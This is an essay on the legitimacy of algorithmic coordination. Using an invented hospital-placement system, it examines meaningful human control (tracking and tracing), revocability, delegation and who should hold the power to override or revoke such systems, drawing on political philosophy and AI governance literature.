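# Revocability and Meaningful Human Control in Algorithmic Coordination

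## Algorithmic coordination, delegation and control: the basic terms

Algorithmic coordination is the use of automated decisions to fit together the actions of many people, organisations or machines. Ride-hailing companies use it to match drivers with passengers, and warehouse operators use it to divide and order the work of their staff. Two conditions help determine whether people should accept such an arrangement. Meaningful human control requires people to have enough influence over the system for its behaviour to respond to human reasons and for a person to be responsible for that behaviour. Revocability requires that an identified party can take back the system's authority to decide, within a known time and without unacceptable losses.

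An invented case helps to distinguish the two. Suppose that a regional health authority ("the region") uses one system to assign patients to ten hospitals. Every minute, the system makes these assignments based on free beds, staff on duty, ambulance positions and the condition of waiting patients. The region's board adopted the system by resolution, and each hospital joined by signing an agreement. A duty officer watches the assignments from a control room. One evening, the system sends a woman with a broken hip to Hospital 7, forty kilometres from her home, although Hospital 3 is much closer.

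### Five ways to intervene

The region could require the duty officer to approve each placement before the ambulance leaves. It could instead let her override a placement and redirect the woman to Hospital 3 while the system keeps placing everyone else. The woman could appeal afterwards to a review panel. Hospital 7 could leave the scheme. The region could also use revocation, which ends the system's authority to place anyone.

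| Act | Who performs it | When it can work | What remains in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Duty officer | Before the placement takes effect | The system's authority to propose the next placement |
| Override | Duty officer | While the patient can still go elsewhere | The system's authority and, at first, all other placements |
| Appeal | Patient | After the placement | The placement itself, unless the panel can order a transfer |
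| Leaving | One hospital | After any notice period in its agreement | The system's authority over the other nine hospitals |
| Revocation | The region | Once the region has decided and its order has reached the system | Placements that hospitals and crews have already accepted |

These acts are poor substitutes for one another. Even a perfect override would not let a duty officer end the scheme. The board could end it next month, but that would not help a woman who is already in the ambulance. Her journey would be a residual effect of revocation, meaning an action that still takes effect because a crew accepted it before the revocation. The region would also need a fallback, meaning an arrangement that takes over the task, perhaps the old practice of hospitals telephoning one another. If Hospital 7 leaves, it takes back what it granted over its own beds, but the region's grant to the system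 stands, and the other nine hospitals receive the patients Hospital 7 no longer takes.

Coordination also means that each intervention in one case affects others. If Hospital 3 has one free bed and the duty officer gives it to the woman, the next patient must travel elsewhere. By contrast, a bank clerk who reverses an automated loan refusal rarely affects the next applicant.

Other writers use related terms for this kind of arrangement. Ulbricht and Yeung, in *Algorithmic regulation*, assess the concept of that name, which Yeung set out in 2017 to describe a mode of social coordination and control. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, uses "algorithmic intermediaries" for the computational systems through which people now connect, and stresses that these systems monitor the relations they mediate and intervene in them in real time. The hospital system connects patients, crews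 and wards that may never speak to one another, and intervenes by changing the options of all of them every minute.

### Who delegates, and who only receives the decision

Delegation means giving another party or a system authority to decide or act on one's behalf within stated limits. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the other party acts. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, takes the idea from the study of organisations, where an actor who delegates remains concerned by the consequences. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish delegating a job from dividing it into smaller ones. Delegating also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

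The simplest version of delegation comes from computer security. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice authorises a software agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The authority lapses automatically after the second time, and Alice remains the accountable owner throughout. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a general definition, in which a principal transfers a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act, and keeps the authority that the mandate reserves. The limits must still apply when the agent delegates further. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent delegating part of a task should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. If the hospital system hands ambulance routing to another firm's software, that software should not gain any control over beds.

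When a principal delegates a task, the agent knows things the principal does not, and no design removes this problem entirely. Principal-agent theory, which economists developed for such relations, starts from this fact. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) illustrates it with a car owner and a mechanic. The owner cannot watch every step of the repair, and insisting on doing so would defeat the purpose of hiring a mechanic. The region is in much the same position. It adopted the system because no official can compare ten hospitals every minute, so it cannot exercise control by working out each placement again.

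The woman with the broken hip is a decision subject, a person about whom the system decides, and she has delegated nothing. Dowding and Taylor separate harms to users who had some say in adopting an algorithm from harms to people who had none, and they call the latter algorithmic externalities. Their example is a police force that relies on biased crime data, where the harms fall mainly on the people whom the police target. They then set such harms aside to study users, which is reasonable for their purpose but leaves out the patient.

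The hospital case has three parties with different powers. The region, as principal, can revoke the system's authority but does not follow individual placements. The duty officer sees the placements and can override them, but she cannot end the scheme. The patient bears the result and can only appeal. If she lives in the region, she can vote for the board, which perhaps makes her an indirect principal, but a vote every few years gives her no control over tonight's ambulance. A visitor from another region has no vote.

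### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of human involvement relies on a few labels. Dowding and Taylor adopt a version in which a human is in the loop when the algorithm recommends and the human decides, on the loop when the algorithm decides and the human can override it, and out of the loop when nobody can override individual decisions. An expert group's ethics guidelines on the European Commission's website add a "human-in-command" approach, meaning the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use it. Under these definitions, a duty officer who must confirm every placement is in the loop, and the region's board is in command.

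*Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces "human in the loop" to a 1958 Naval Research Laboratory report and to earlier work on missile fire control. Engineers at the time treated the human operator as a component that should behave as simply as possible, ideally like an amplifier. Later writers used the phrase for people who take part in simulations, for people who train a learning algorithm, and sometimes for any human involvement at all.

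The definitions still conflict. Anderson and Fort report that the European expert group counts a human as in the loop if that person can intervene in every decision cycle. A duty officer who may override any placement but need not approve it is therefore on the loop by Dowding and Taylor's definition but in the loop by the expert group's. *Principles into Practice*, a text on the ethics of military AI, adds that many people who use the phrase never define which loop they mean. The region's board, for example, is out of the loop that runs every minute but in the loop that runs once a year, when it decides whether to renew the contract.

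The larger problem is that the labels describe a person's place in the process but not whether the person has any effect on the decisions. Agreeing on definitions would not solve this. Suppose the duty officer must confirm one placement a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift. Her screen shows the recommended hospital and a button, but no list of free beds elsewhere. She is in the loop under either definition, but she changes nothing. This is nominal oversight, in which a person formally approves decisions but cannot, or in practice does not, change them.

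The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a related distinction between formal and real authority in 1997. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies it to AI decision support. Real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, so a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it while managers keep the formal authority to sign off, as the duty officer does with the button.

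An override can also fail after the officer has used it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion. The tool must let the physician change the result, and the change must then take effect. In the control room, the duty officer might redirect the woman to Hospital 3, only for the system to recalculate a minute later and send her back to Hospital 7. Conversely, people outside the minute-by-minute loop can have a large effect. If the board rules that no hip patient may travel more than twenty kilometres, it changes many placements without reviewing any of them.

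*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that formal human presence satisfies accountability. It distinguishes an institution's ability to govern a system from its legitimacy to do so. A region with every legal right over the hospital system, but no staff who can change its settings, would have legitimacy without ability.

### Legitimacy, and three things it is not

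Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, treat it as a relation between the decision-makers who hold power through an automated system and the people subject to that power. Following Lazar, they divide questions about power into who exercises it, how, and for what ends. Legitimacy concerns who exercises power, and they argue that much writing on automated decisions answers one of the other two questions instead.

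Acceptance is the easiest to mistake for legitimacy. Enron, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo all passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct became public, so public belief was a bad guide to what they were entitled to do. Stone and Mittelstadt expect the gap between acceptance and legitimacy to be wider with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day and because such systems look objective. Some authors use "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of recognition. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), for example, argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary when the system cannot give comprehensible reasons. This matters a good deal for whether patients will tolerate the hospital system, but it does not settle whether the region may impose it.

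Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish the ability to make better decisions from the right to make them. In their example, a friend spends impulsively and invests badly. You would manage the friend's money better, but that gives you no right to do so. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) applies the same distinction to software agents, since a model may be certain about a decision it has no authority to make.

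The example for fairness is COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that American judges have used in decisions on pretrial detention. A large literature asks whether its errors fall evenly on different groups. Stone and Mittelstadt instead point out that the tool gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over detention that the state had previously held. Northpointe would keep that influence even if the tool had no disparities. The hospital system could raise the same difficulty. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that existing legitimate powers need no fresh justification, so the region may already be entitled to direct admissions. But the firm that decides how many minutes of travel outweigh an hour of waiting is a new party, and perhaps nobody has authorised it to make that choice.

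Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, let results count towards legitimacy itself, so that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative would. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a complaint remains even when the results are good. They concede that good ends can justify an illegitimate body in acting, as when apartheid South Africa enforced laws against murder. By the same reasoning, a region without a proper mandate might be right to keep the hospital system running through an epidemic, but it would still have to answer to its patients about the mandate.

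### Where the two conditions come from

The idea of meaningful human control comes mainly from the debate over lethal autonomous weapons and the worry that nobody would be responsible for what such weapons did. Its main philosophical version has two parts, tracking and tracing. Tracking concerns whether the system responds to reasons, and tracing concerns whether an outcome can be linked back to a responsible person. The idea has since spread to civilian coordination. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) applies it to streets that automated vehicles share with vulnerable road users.

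Revocability has its roots in political theory, agency law and computer security. Political theorists ask how a people can hold its rulers to their terms and replace them. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, generally lets a principal withdraw the agent's authority. The problem is harder in administrative law, because public agencies often know more than the legislatures that created them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law to consider when people who govern AI should delegate parts of that work to AI systems and when humans should keep taking part. In computer security, revocation means cancelling a credential. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that users should also be able to end a software proxy's authority without losing their account, and that the withdrawal should stop pending automated actions.

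Revocability and meaningful human control can each exist without the other. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that, without a human decision, cancel an agent's permissions along a whole chain of delegation when its reputation score suddenly drops. Conversely, a duty officer might be able to override a system effectively even though the region is contractually bound to keep it for twenty years.

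No established doctrine appears to join revocability and meaningful human control. Mateescu probably comes nearest, with five conditions for legitimate delegation: authorisation, bounded scope, intelligible oversight, contestability and the preservation of users' practical capacities. The account combines oversight with revocation, since users must be able to suspend, modify or revoke their authorisation. But it concerns a user and that user's own agent, such as Microsoft's Copilot Actions booking a restaurant table, and its stated aim is "meaningful human agency" rather than control. The user in that example is the principal, the overseer and the person affected by a mistake. The hospital case divides these roles among the region, the duty officer and the patient, who cannot revoke an authority she never granted. Requiring both conditions of a coordinating system is therefore a proposal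 that needs its own arguments.

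## Why legitimate coordination might require control and revocability

The argument for requiring both conditions has three premises:

1. Whoever coordinates other people by algorithm exercises power over them.
2. Such power is legitimate only if the people subject to it, or their authorised representatives, can control it.
3. Controlling a delegate requires the ability to correct its decisions and to end its authority.

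If these premises are true, algorithmic coordination is legitimate only when the people subject to it, or their representatives, can correct the system's decisions and end its authority. The premises come from authors who disagree about much else, and each premise faces a serious objection.

In the hospital example, the system is the region's delegate, not the patients'. Patients can control it only through the region, so the argument requires that patients be able to control the region and that the region be able to control the system. This requirement is not met if the region answers to its voters but cannot change the system, or if it can change the system at will but answers to nobody.

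### Coordination with and without a ruler

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes power over others as a relation in which one agent can significantly affect another's interests, options, beliefs and desires, while the other cannot do the same in return. The hospital system gives the region this kind of power. It determines where a patient receives treatment, which hospitals a crew can drive to and what the duty officer believes about free beds. Lazar measures power by its degree (how strongly it affects people), its scope (how much of their lives it covers) and its concentration (how many people one party holds it over). The region's power is narrow in scope because it concerns only hospital admissions. But its degree can be very high, and a single board holds it over everyone who falls ill in the region.

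Automation can increase power even when the rules stay the same. In Lazar's example, software enforces a car lease by disabling the car if the driver misses a payment. The bank would once have had to start debt collection, which was unreliable. The penalty is now nearly certain, which gives the bank more power over the driver.

Some coordination has no ruler, however. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how a practice such as driving on the right can sustain itself, because each driver wants to keep right as long as the others do. The ten hospitals could coordinate in a similar way if each showed a green light when it had a free bed and every crew drove to the nearest green light. An algorithm that only found the nearest light would greatly affect where patients went, but it is hard to say who would be exercising power over them.

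Lazar would probably accept this. Social theorists have debated for decades whether social structures can hold power, and he reserves the word "power" for agents because other concepts already describe how structures distribute benefits and burdens. The premise that coordinators exercise power should therefore cover only coordination whose rules some identifiable party can set or change.

This excludes fewer systems than one might expect. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple built a Bluetooth protocol that let phones warn their owners of possible exposure. The protocol was decentralised, so it resembled a convention among phones. But it could not support the manual contact tracing that health authorities were doing, and apps could not work well on most phones without it. Lazar concludes that the two firms had decided for everyone how to weigh privacy against public health. The hospital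 system involves a similar choice, because someone had to decide how many minutes of travel outweigh an hour of waiting, and that number can still be changed.

Once a system learns its own rules, it is less clear who holds the power. On Lazar's account, the people who deploy a system hold the power as long as they effectively control it. If the system acts on what it has learned at a speed and scale they cannot control, perhaps the system itself holds the power. If the region lost control of the hospital system, patients would remain just as subject to its decisions, and perhaps no one could answer for those decisions.

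### Why the people subject to power should control it

The idea that rulers hold power conditionally is much older than computing. Locke, in *Second Treatise* (1689), called a legislature's power "only a Fiduciary Power to act for certain ends", meaning power held for someone else's benefit. He argued that when legislators act against the purpose of the trust, their power returns to the people who gave it, and they may place it elsewhere. He also argued that whoever appoints a deputy should judge whether the deputy has acted well, and "must, by having deputed him have still a Power to discard him".

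Philip Pettit gives a different reason for control in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kindly master is still unfree. Pettit calls this condition domination, and a ruler cannot end it just by behaving well. People need ways to contest what the ruler does and compel a response. *Digital Domination* (2025) places this view in a long tradition, in which early modern feminists such as Mary Wollstonecraft and Mary Astell extended the criticism of arbitrary political power to men's power over women. It argues that AI calls for a further extension.

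In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) does not rely on Pettit's ideal. He thinks that removing every possibility of domination is impossible, that trying to do so would be undesirable, and that the ideal conflates several concerns. He relies instead on three values: freedom from wrongful interference and the risk of it, relations between people as equals, and a community's ability to shape the terms on which it lives. He still reaches a conclusion close to Pettit's. Those who govern in high-stakes matters must act within clear limits and by public rules, and the people or their representatives must be able to challenge decisions and ultimately replace the people who made them. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar explains why such limits help. If patients can force the region to keep to its rules, they also have power over the region.

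Lazar likens authorising a ruler to giving consent. Both make permissible what would otherwise be wrong, and people can withdraw either. But they can only withdraw an authorisation if they know it exists and what it covers. He imagines a town that lets a computer choose 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, none of the constables can prove their authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any.

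This is why he thinks those who govern by algorithm must be able to explain what they do. They owe explanations to the people whose freedom the system limits, but primarily to the political community that authorises its use. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to work out whether the region is using its power legitimately. The region would therefore have to publish how the system ranks patients. It should also be able to explain a patient's placement on request, though it would not have to send every patient an explanation.

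In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people both to participate in them and to understand them. He uses "algocracy" to mean governance in which computer algorithms structure and constrain how people take part. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing the scope for both participation and understanding.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software places each item on whichever shelf has room. The workers know that this saves space, but they cannot find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public decisions could come to depend on software in the same way. He thinks citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors a system relies on, not just know its general purpose. Even so, he is reluctant to block such systems, because they may detect tax evasion that understaffed agencies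 miss, and careful design may remove some human bias.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies to Danaher that opacity makes a government illegitimate only through the violations of public rights and official obligations it leads to. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, which casts doubt on judging them by standards made for human rulers. This may be right about a society governed by an algorithm alone, but the region still has obligations to its patients after it adopts the hospital system, and opacity makes it harder to check whether the region meets them.

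*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) argues that legislatures give American public agencies power because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. On this view, an agency that hands its decisions to software it does not understand gives up the qualities that justified its power. The argument does not depend on any general theory of freedom.

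Calo and Citron's main case is from Arkansas, where in 2016 the Department of Human Services stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed and used an algorithm instead, hoping to save money. The system cut the care of an amputee because he had no "foot problems". Officials later admitted that they did not know how it worked, and the agency and its partners conceded in court that in many instances they lacked the expertise to detect its errors. Calo and Citron recommend that agencies adopt technology where it adds to the expertise and flexibility that justify having agencies, rather than give it up altogether.

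This argument is more about the region's control of the system than the patients' control of the region. Voters let the board direct admissions partly because it employs people who understand hospitals. If the board buys a system that none of its staff can check, it keeps the legal power to direct admissions but loses one of the main reasons for having that power.

### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory of authority makes control by the people look unnecessary. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally justified by showing that people act better on the reasons they already have when they follow its directives than when they judge for themselves. He called this the service conception, since the authority serves the people it directs. An ambulance crew, for example, already has reason to take each patient to the hospital that can treat her soonest.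 If the system chooses hospitals better than the crew does, the crew would lose the benefit by working out every choice again. On Raz's account, they should follow the system even if neither they nor the patient controls it.

Stone and Mittelstadt reject such views because being good at managing a friend's money gives no one the right to manage it. Raz could agree, because he recognised that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Personal finances may be one of those matters, but choosing among ten hospitals from the back of an ambulance probably isn't.

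A better reply is that Raz's condition can hold at first and later fail. A ward may close, or a software update may make the system's choices worse. Somebody has to notice this and be able to correct or replace the system, or crews will keep following an authority that no longer serves them. Raz's account therefore gives a practical reason for control, but only as a way to protect good results, not as part of what makes the authority legitimate.

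Philosophers still disagree about whether patients would have grounds to complain about a perfectly reliable system that they had no power to change. Lazar's account implies that they would, because they would be living under a power they had not authorised and could not remove. A follower of Raz might see no grounds for complaint. Danaher takes a middle position, counting both results and procedures towards legitimacy. The claim that legitimacy always requires control by the people is therefore contested, but the case for such control is much stronger when the system might go wrong. Since every real hospital system might go wrong, the disagreement matters less in practice.

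### A well-controlled system can still dominate

Suppose the region solves all its technical problems. The duty officer can see every free bed, her overrides take effect at once, and the board can shut the system down within a minute and return to telephone calls. But suppose the board appoints its own successors, keeps its rules secret and lets the review panel give only advice. The board could then send patients from a poor district to the most distant hospital and keep the nearer beds for others. The region would still have excellent control over the system. On Pettit's account, the board would dominate these patients even if it never did this, because they could do nothing to stop it.

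Better operator control can make domination easier. A duty officer who can change any placement can also give the last bed at Hospital 3 to a friend. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that limiting human discretion can protect minorities from officials' biases. *Digital Domination* describes a related suggestion by Sparks and Jayaram that government by algorithm may protect people from domination better than human rule does, though they recognise that algorithms could also make domination worse.

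In the hospital case, a fixed rule leaves the duty officer less room for favouritism, but it does not restrain the board that writes the rule. Operator control is therefore not enough for legitimacy. Patients need someone outside the control room who can hold the board to account, such as voters who can replace it or a panel whose rulings it must follow.

### Slow revocation and no revocation

The remaining premise is that controlling a delegate requires the power both to correct it and to dismiss it. If the region could only correct a bad system, it could never replace it with a better one. A duty officer who had to change every third placement might prevent most of the harm, but the region would be doing the work twice. Dismissal alone would be too crude, because the board would have to either ignore one bad placement or end the whole scheme.

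The main objection is that people value some institutions because they are hard to revoke. A government may want lower interest rates before an election than it would otherwise choose, so its promise of low inflation is more believable if an independent central bank sets them. An entrenched constitution stops a temporary majority from abolishing a minority's rights. Someone with bipolar disorder might use a Ulysses contract to authorise treatment in advance, expecting to refuse it during an episode. Being able to revoke these commitments on demand would defeat their purpose.

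The region could have similar reasons for limiting its own control over the system. If the board suspended the system whenever a newspaper complained about a transfer, hospitals could not plan their staffing. Board members might also be tempted to intervene on behalf of the districts that elected them.

But most of these commitments can still be revoked, though only slowly or under certain conditions. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the British Treasury can issue an order directing the Bank on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but the order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it. The United States added Prohibition to its constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. Ulysses expected his crew to untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens.

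Locke's own view was closer to this than his remark about discarding a deputy suggests. He held that people who have set up a lasting legislature get their power back only when a fixed term ends or when the rulers forfeit it by misconduct. He also thought people were slow to use this right, putting up with great mistakes and many bad laws and rising only after a long series of abuses that all point the same way. Locke therefore supports a power to revoke for good cause or at the end of a term, which is weaker than a power to revoke at will but is enough for the argument for revocability.

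Some rules cannot be revoked by ordinary legal means. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would affect certain principles, including the protection of human dignity. Such a rule limits what every government may do without giving any particular decision-maker permanent authority. A ban on ever ranking patients by wealth would be a rule of this kind. A twenty-year contract for one hospital system would be different because it would entrench the party making the decisions. Unlike Ulysses, who chose his own restraints, the board would also be binding patients who never agreed to the contract, including some who are not yet born.

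How quickly revocation must happen depends partly on whether a later remedy can undo the harm. Locke compared two thieves. One threatens a traveller with a sword for a purse that may hold less than a shilling. The other refuses to return £100 that the traveller asked him to hold, and draws his sword only to stop the traveller from taking it back. Locke allowed the traveller to kill the first thief but not even to hurt the second, because a court can restore money but not a life. By the same reasoning, a yearly review might be enough for a system that assigns parking spaces but not for one that places emergency patients.

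The number of decisions made during the delay also matters. If it took a year to repeal each body's authority, the Bank of England's committee, which normally sets interest rates eight times a year, would make about eight more decisions. The hospital system, which makes a round of assignments every minute, would make more than half a million. Slow revocation is therefore acceptable for such a system only if someone can override or suspend it in the meantime. Locke called it mockery to tell people that they may provide for themselves once the evil is past cure. The region would face a further problem if nobody remembered how to place patients without the system by the time it could be revoked.

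### Who should hold the power to revoke

The power to end the system's authority could belong to individual patients, an official or the whole community. The table compares these options for the hospital system.

| Holder | What the holder could end | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patient | The system's authority over her own placement | Immediate, if another hospital can take her | She may have no real alternative, and her refusal may take a bed from someone else |
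| Official with a legal power to suspend | The system's authority for a limited time or area | Minutes or hours | The official may lack information or answer to nobody |
| Voters or their elected assembly | The whole scheme | Months or years | A majority may ignore harm to a few people |

Giving the power to individuals would suit a theory of legitimacy based on consent, but Stone and Mittelstadt explain why that theory works badly for important automated decisions. Consent has to be informed and voluntary, yet people often do not know that a system is deciding about them, and many cannot go elsewhere. Poor and marginalised people tend to have the fewest alternatives. Similarly, refusing Hospital 7 helps a patient with a broken hip only if another hospital has room.

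Coordination is also a reason not to let individuals revoke the whole scheme. Locke held that the power individuals give to a society cannot return to them separately while the society lasts, because otherwise there could be no community. If any one patient could end the system's authority over everyone, hospitals could not rely on it. Individuals need the much narrower power to contest their own placements.

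An official can act faster than an electorate, but many officials have only the knowledge or only the power needed to intervene. *Legality, Legitimacy, and Instrumental Possibility in Human and Computational Governance*, by Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, describes this as typical of administrative organisations. Front-office staff may recognise that a system is mishandling a case but have no power to modify it, while the people who design the system usually do not know about the problems. Organisations then tend to fix only the most frequent or critical failures. The paper concludes that people with legitimate concerns need access to, and control over, the points where someone can intervene. For the region, this suggests giving the power to suspend the system to someone who sees the placements every day and who must justify any suspension to the board.

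Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about collective authorisation. They find the principles of public reason, John Rawls's idea that power should rest on principles no reasonable person would reject, too general for the detailed choices that automated systems require. For example, reasonable people disagree about how many wrongful detentions a court should risk to prevent one crime. Democratic procedures can settle such questions by giving each citizen equal influence over the result.

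Voters would not have to make technical decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt compare the arrangement with insurance, where legislatures and regulators license companies and set limits but do not calculate premiums. An elected assembly could likewise set the longest journey a hip patient may have to make and let engineers work out the placements. Stone and Mittelstadt admit that no actual democracy gives citizens equal influence, so they treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

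Collective power gives little protection to small minorities. Locke, reassuring readers who feared constant revolution, observed that the oppression of "here and there an unfortunate Man" does not move the people to act. A patient with a rare disease whom the system always sends to the wrong ward therefore can't rely on the community to step in, and a visitor from another region has no vote. The community should probably hold the power to end the scheme, since the scheme governs everyone, but these patients also need an appeal body that can order the region to change its decisions.

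In Arkansas, a court stopped the algorithm after residents and their lawyers challenged it. The residents could not revoke the system themselves, and they were too small a group to rely on an election. By the time the court ordered it stopped, according to Calo and Citron, the system had already left severely disabled people alone for hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine.

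## Meaningful human control as responsiveness to reasons and traceable responsibility

The Arkansas officials did not know how their algorithm worked, but they could have asked more questions before adopting it. A harder problem arises when nobody could have predicted what a system would do. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. The main philosophical account of meaningful human control tries to explain how people can use such machines without creating this gap.

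### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among several actions. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has a manual in this sense, though an unwritten one. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

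Learning machines do not fit this division. Matthias imagines sixteen lifts that adapt to the traffic in a ninety-floor office tower. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the software had changed its own settings since the lifts went into service. More testing would not have solved the problem, since a machine that learns by trial and error will inevitably make some mistakes. A person also could not supervise all sixteen lifts as they ran.

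The hospital system could create the same gap if it learned from its own placements. But the gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggests. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He dismisses statistical predictions because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not prevent errors. Yet a bus company that skips brake inspections is responsible for the resulting crash, even though it could not have known which bus would fail. Whoever installs a learning system can likewise be responsible for the kinds of error it was likely to make. The remaining gap covers harm of a kind nobody could have foreseen, and harm that any one of several people could have prevented had they understood the whole situation.

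### Guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew on the debate about free will to work out what kind of control responsibility requires. They borrowed from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes determine those actions. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza argued that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has it when the process that leads to her action is moderately responsive to reasons and is her own.

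A process responds to reasons if strong reasons to act differently would lead to a different action in a wide enough range of circumstances. Suppose an agoraphobic sees someone in the street who needs help and agrees that she ought to go out, but her fear keeps her indoors. Her reasons make no difference to what she does, so she lacks guidance control. A brainwashed person's behaviour, by contrast, may respond very well to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's.

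To make a process her own, a person must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for them, and she must have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition, because he knows that the method is random and so cannot blame the coin.

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to arrangements of people and machines, arguing that a machine can be part of the process through which people act. If the hospital system is part of how the region acts, we can ask whether the whole arrangement responds to reasons and whether anyone owns it. The extension is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to apply because the board, the software firm and the duty officer each hold part of the process and may want different things.

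### The tracking condition

Under the tracking condition, a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. This applies however many devices or layers of software lie between a person and the final effect. The system must also respond to the relevant facts, because a system that gets the facts wrong cannot act properly on anyone's reasons.

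The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer beat Nadal at Wimbledon and go to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows last year's final, which Federer also won. You come back, see him serving for the match, and switch off, sure that he is champion. Play resumes and he does win. Your belief is true and you have good grounds for it, but you don't know that he won, because you would believe the same thing if he had lost. Nozick therefore held that you know something only if your belief would have been different had the facts been different.

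Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the same of systems. For the hospital system, this means:

1. If a bed were free, the system would treat it as free, and if it were not, the system would not.
2. If the relevant human reasons were different, the placements would change accordingly.

Good results are therefore not enough. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The hospital system might have learned that Hospital 7 usually has room in the evening, and send patients there without checking. Its placements would look good until Hospital 7 closed a ward one evening. An engineer could not find this fault in past results and would have to test situations that have not happened yet. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a threshold of reliability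 that depends on the purpose, so the system need not be perfect.

### The tracing condition

The requirement that the process be the person's own becomes the tracing condition. Philosophers already use tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. She may be unable to control the car by then, but she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving.

For a system to satisfy tracing, at least one person who helps design, program, operate or deploy it must meet two requirements:

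1. The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame or otherwise judge them for those effects because of their role.

Suppose the software firm's engineers know the hospital system handles rare diseases badly, but consider the placements the region's business. The board accepts responsibility for every placement, but believes the system handles all diseases well. Nobody meets both requirements, so tracing fails even though nobody has lied or broken a rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders.

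Tracing is therefore useful before anything goes wrong. An engineer who knows about the fault and expects to be held responsible for it has a reason to fix it, but neither group in this example has that reason.

### Why nobody has to be at the controls

Neither condition requires anyone to operate the system when it acts. Tracking depends on how the system would behave if the reasons or facts were different, which people can settle in advance. If the system reliably keeps to the board's twenty-kilometre limit for hip patients, a placement made at three in the morning still tracks the board's reasons. Tracing depends on someone's understanding, which may also come earlier. Meaningful human control could thus exist with nobody in the control room, but a duty officer who confirms 480 placements without seeing the alternatives does not provide it.

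People can also improve tracking without changing the software. An automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane, because it will never encounter the situations it handles badly.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with writers on autonomous weapons who want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they also reject the suggestion that commanders need only follow an approved procedure before deploying a weapon, since people can follow a procedure perfectly without understanding the machine.

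They illustrate earlier responsibility with an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The system swerves on its own in an emergency, but the pilot can override it. Before the flight, the pilot should find out, personally or through inspectors, whether he will be able to intervene from the cockpit if he has to. If he skips this check and later cannot prevent a collision, he may be responsible because of that earlier failure. If the designers made the check impossible, they may be responsible instead. Perhaps the region should be held to the same standard as the pilot, and refuse to sign a contract until it has confirmed that its duty officers can intervene.

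### A car whose driver must take over

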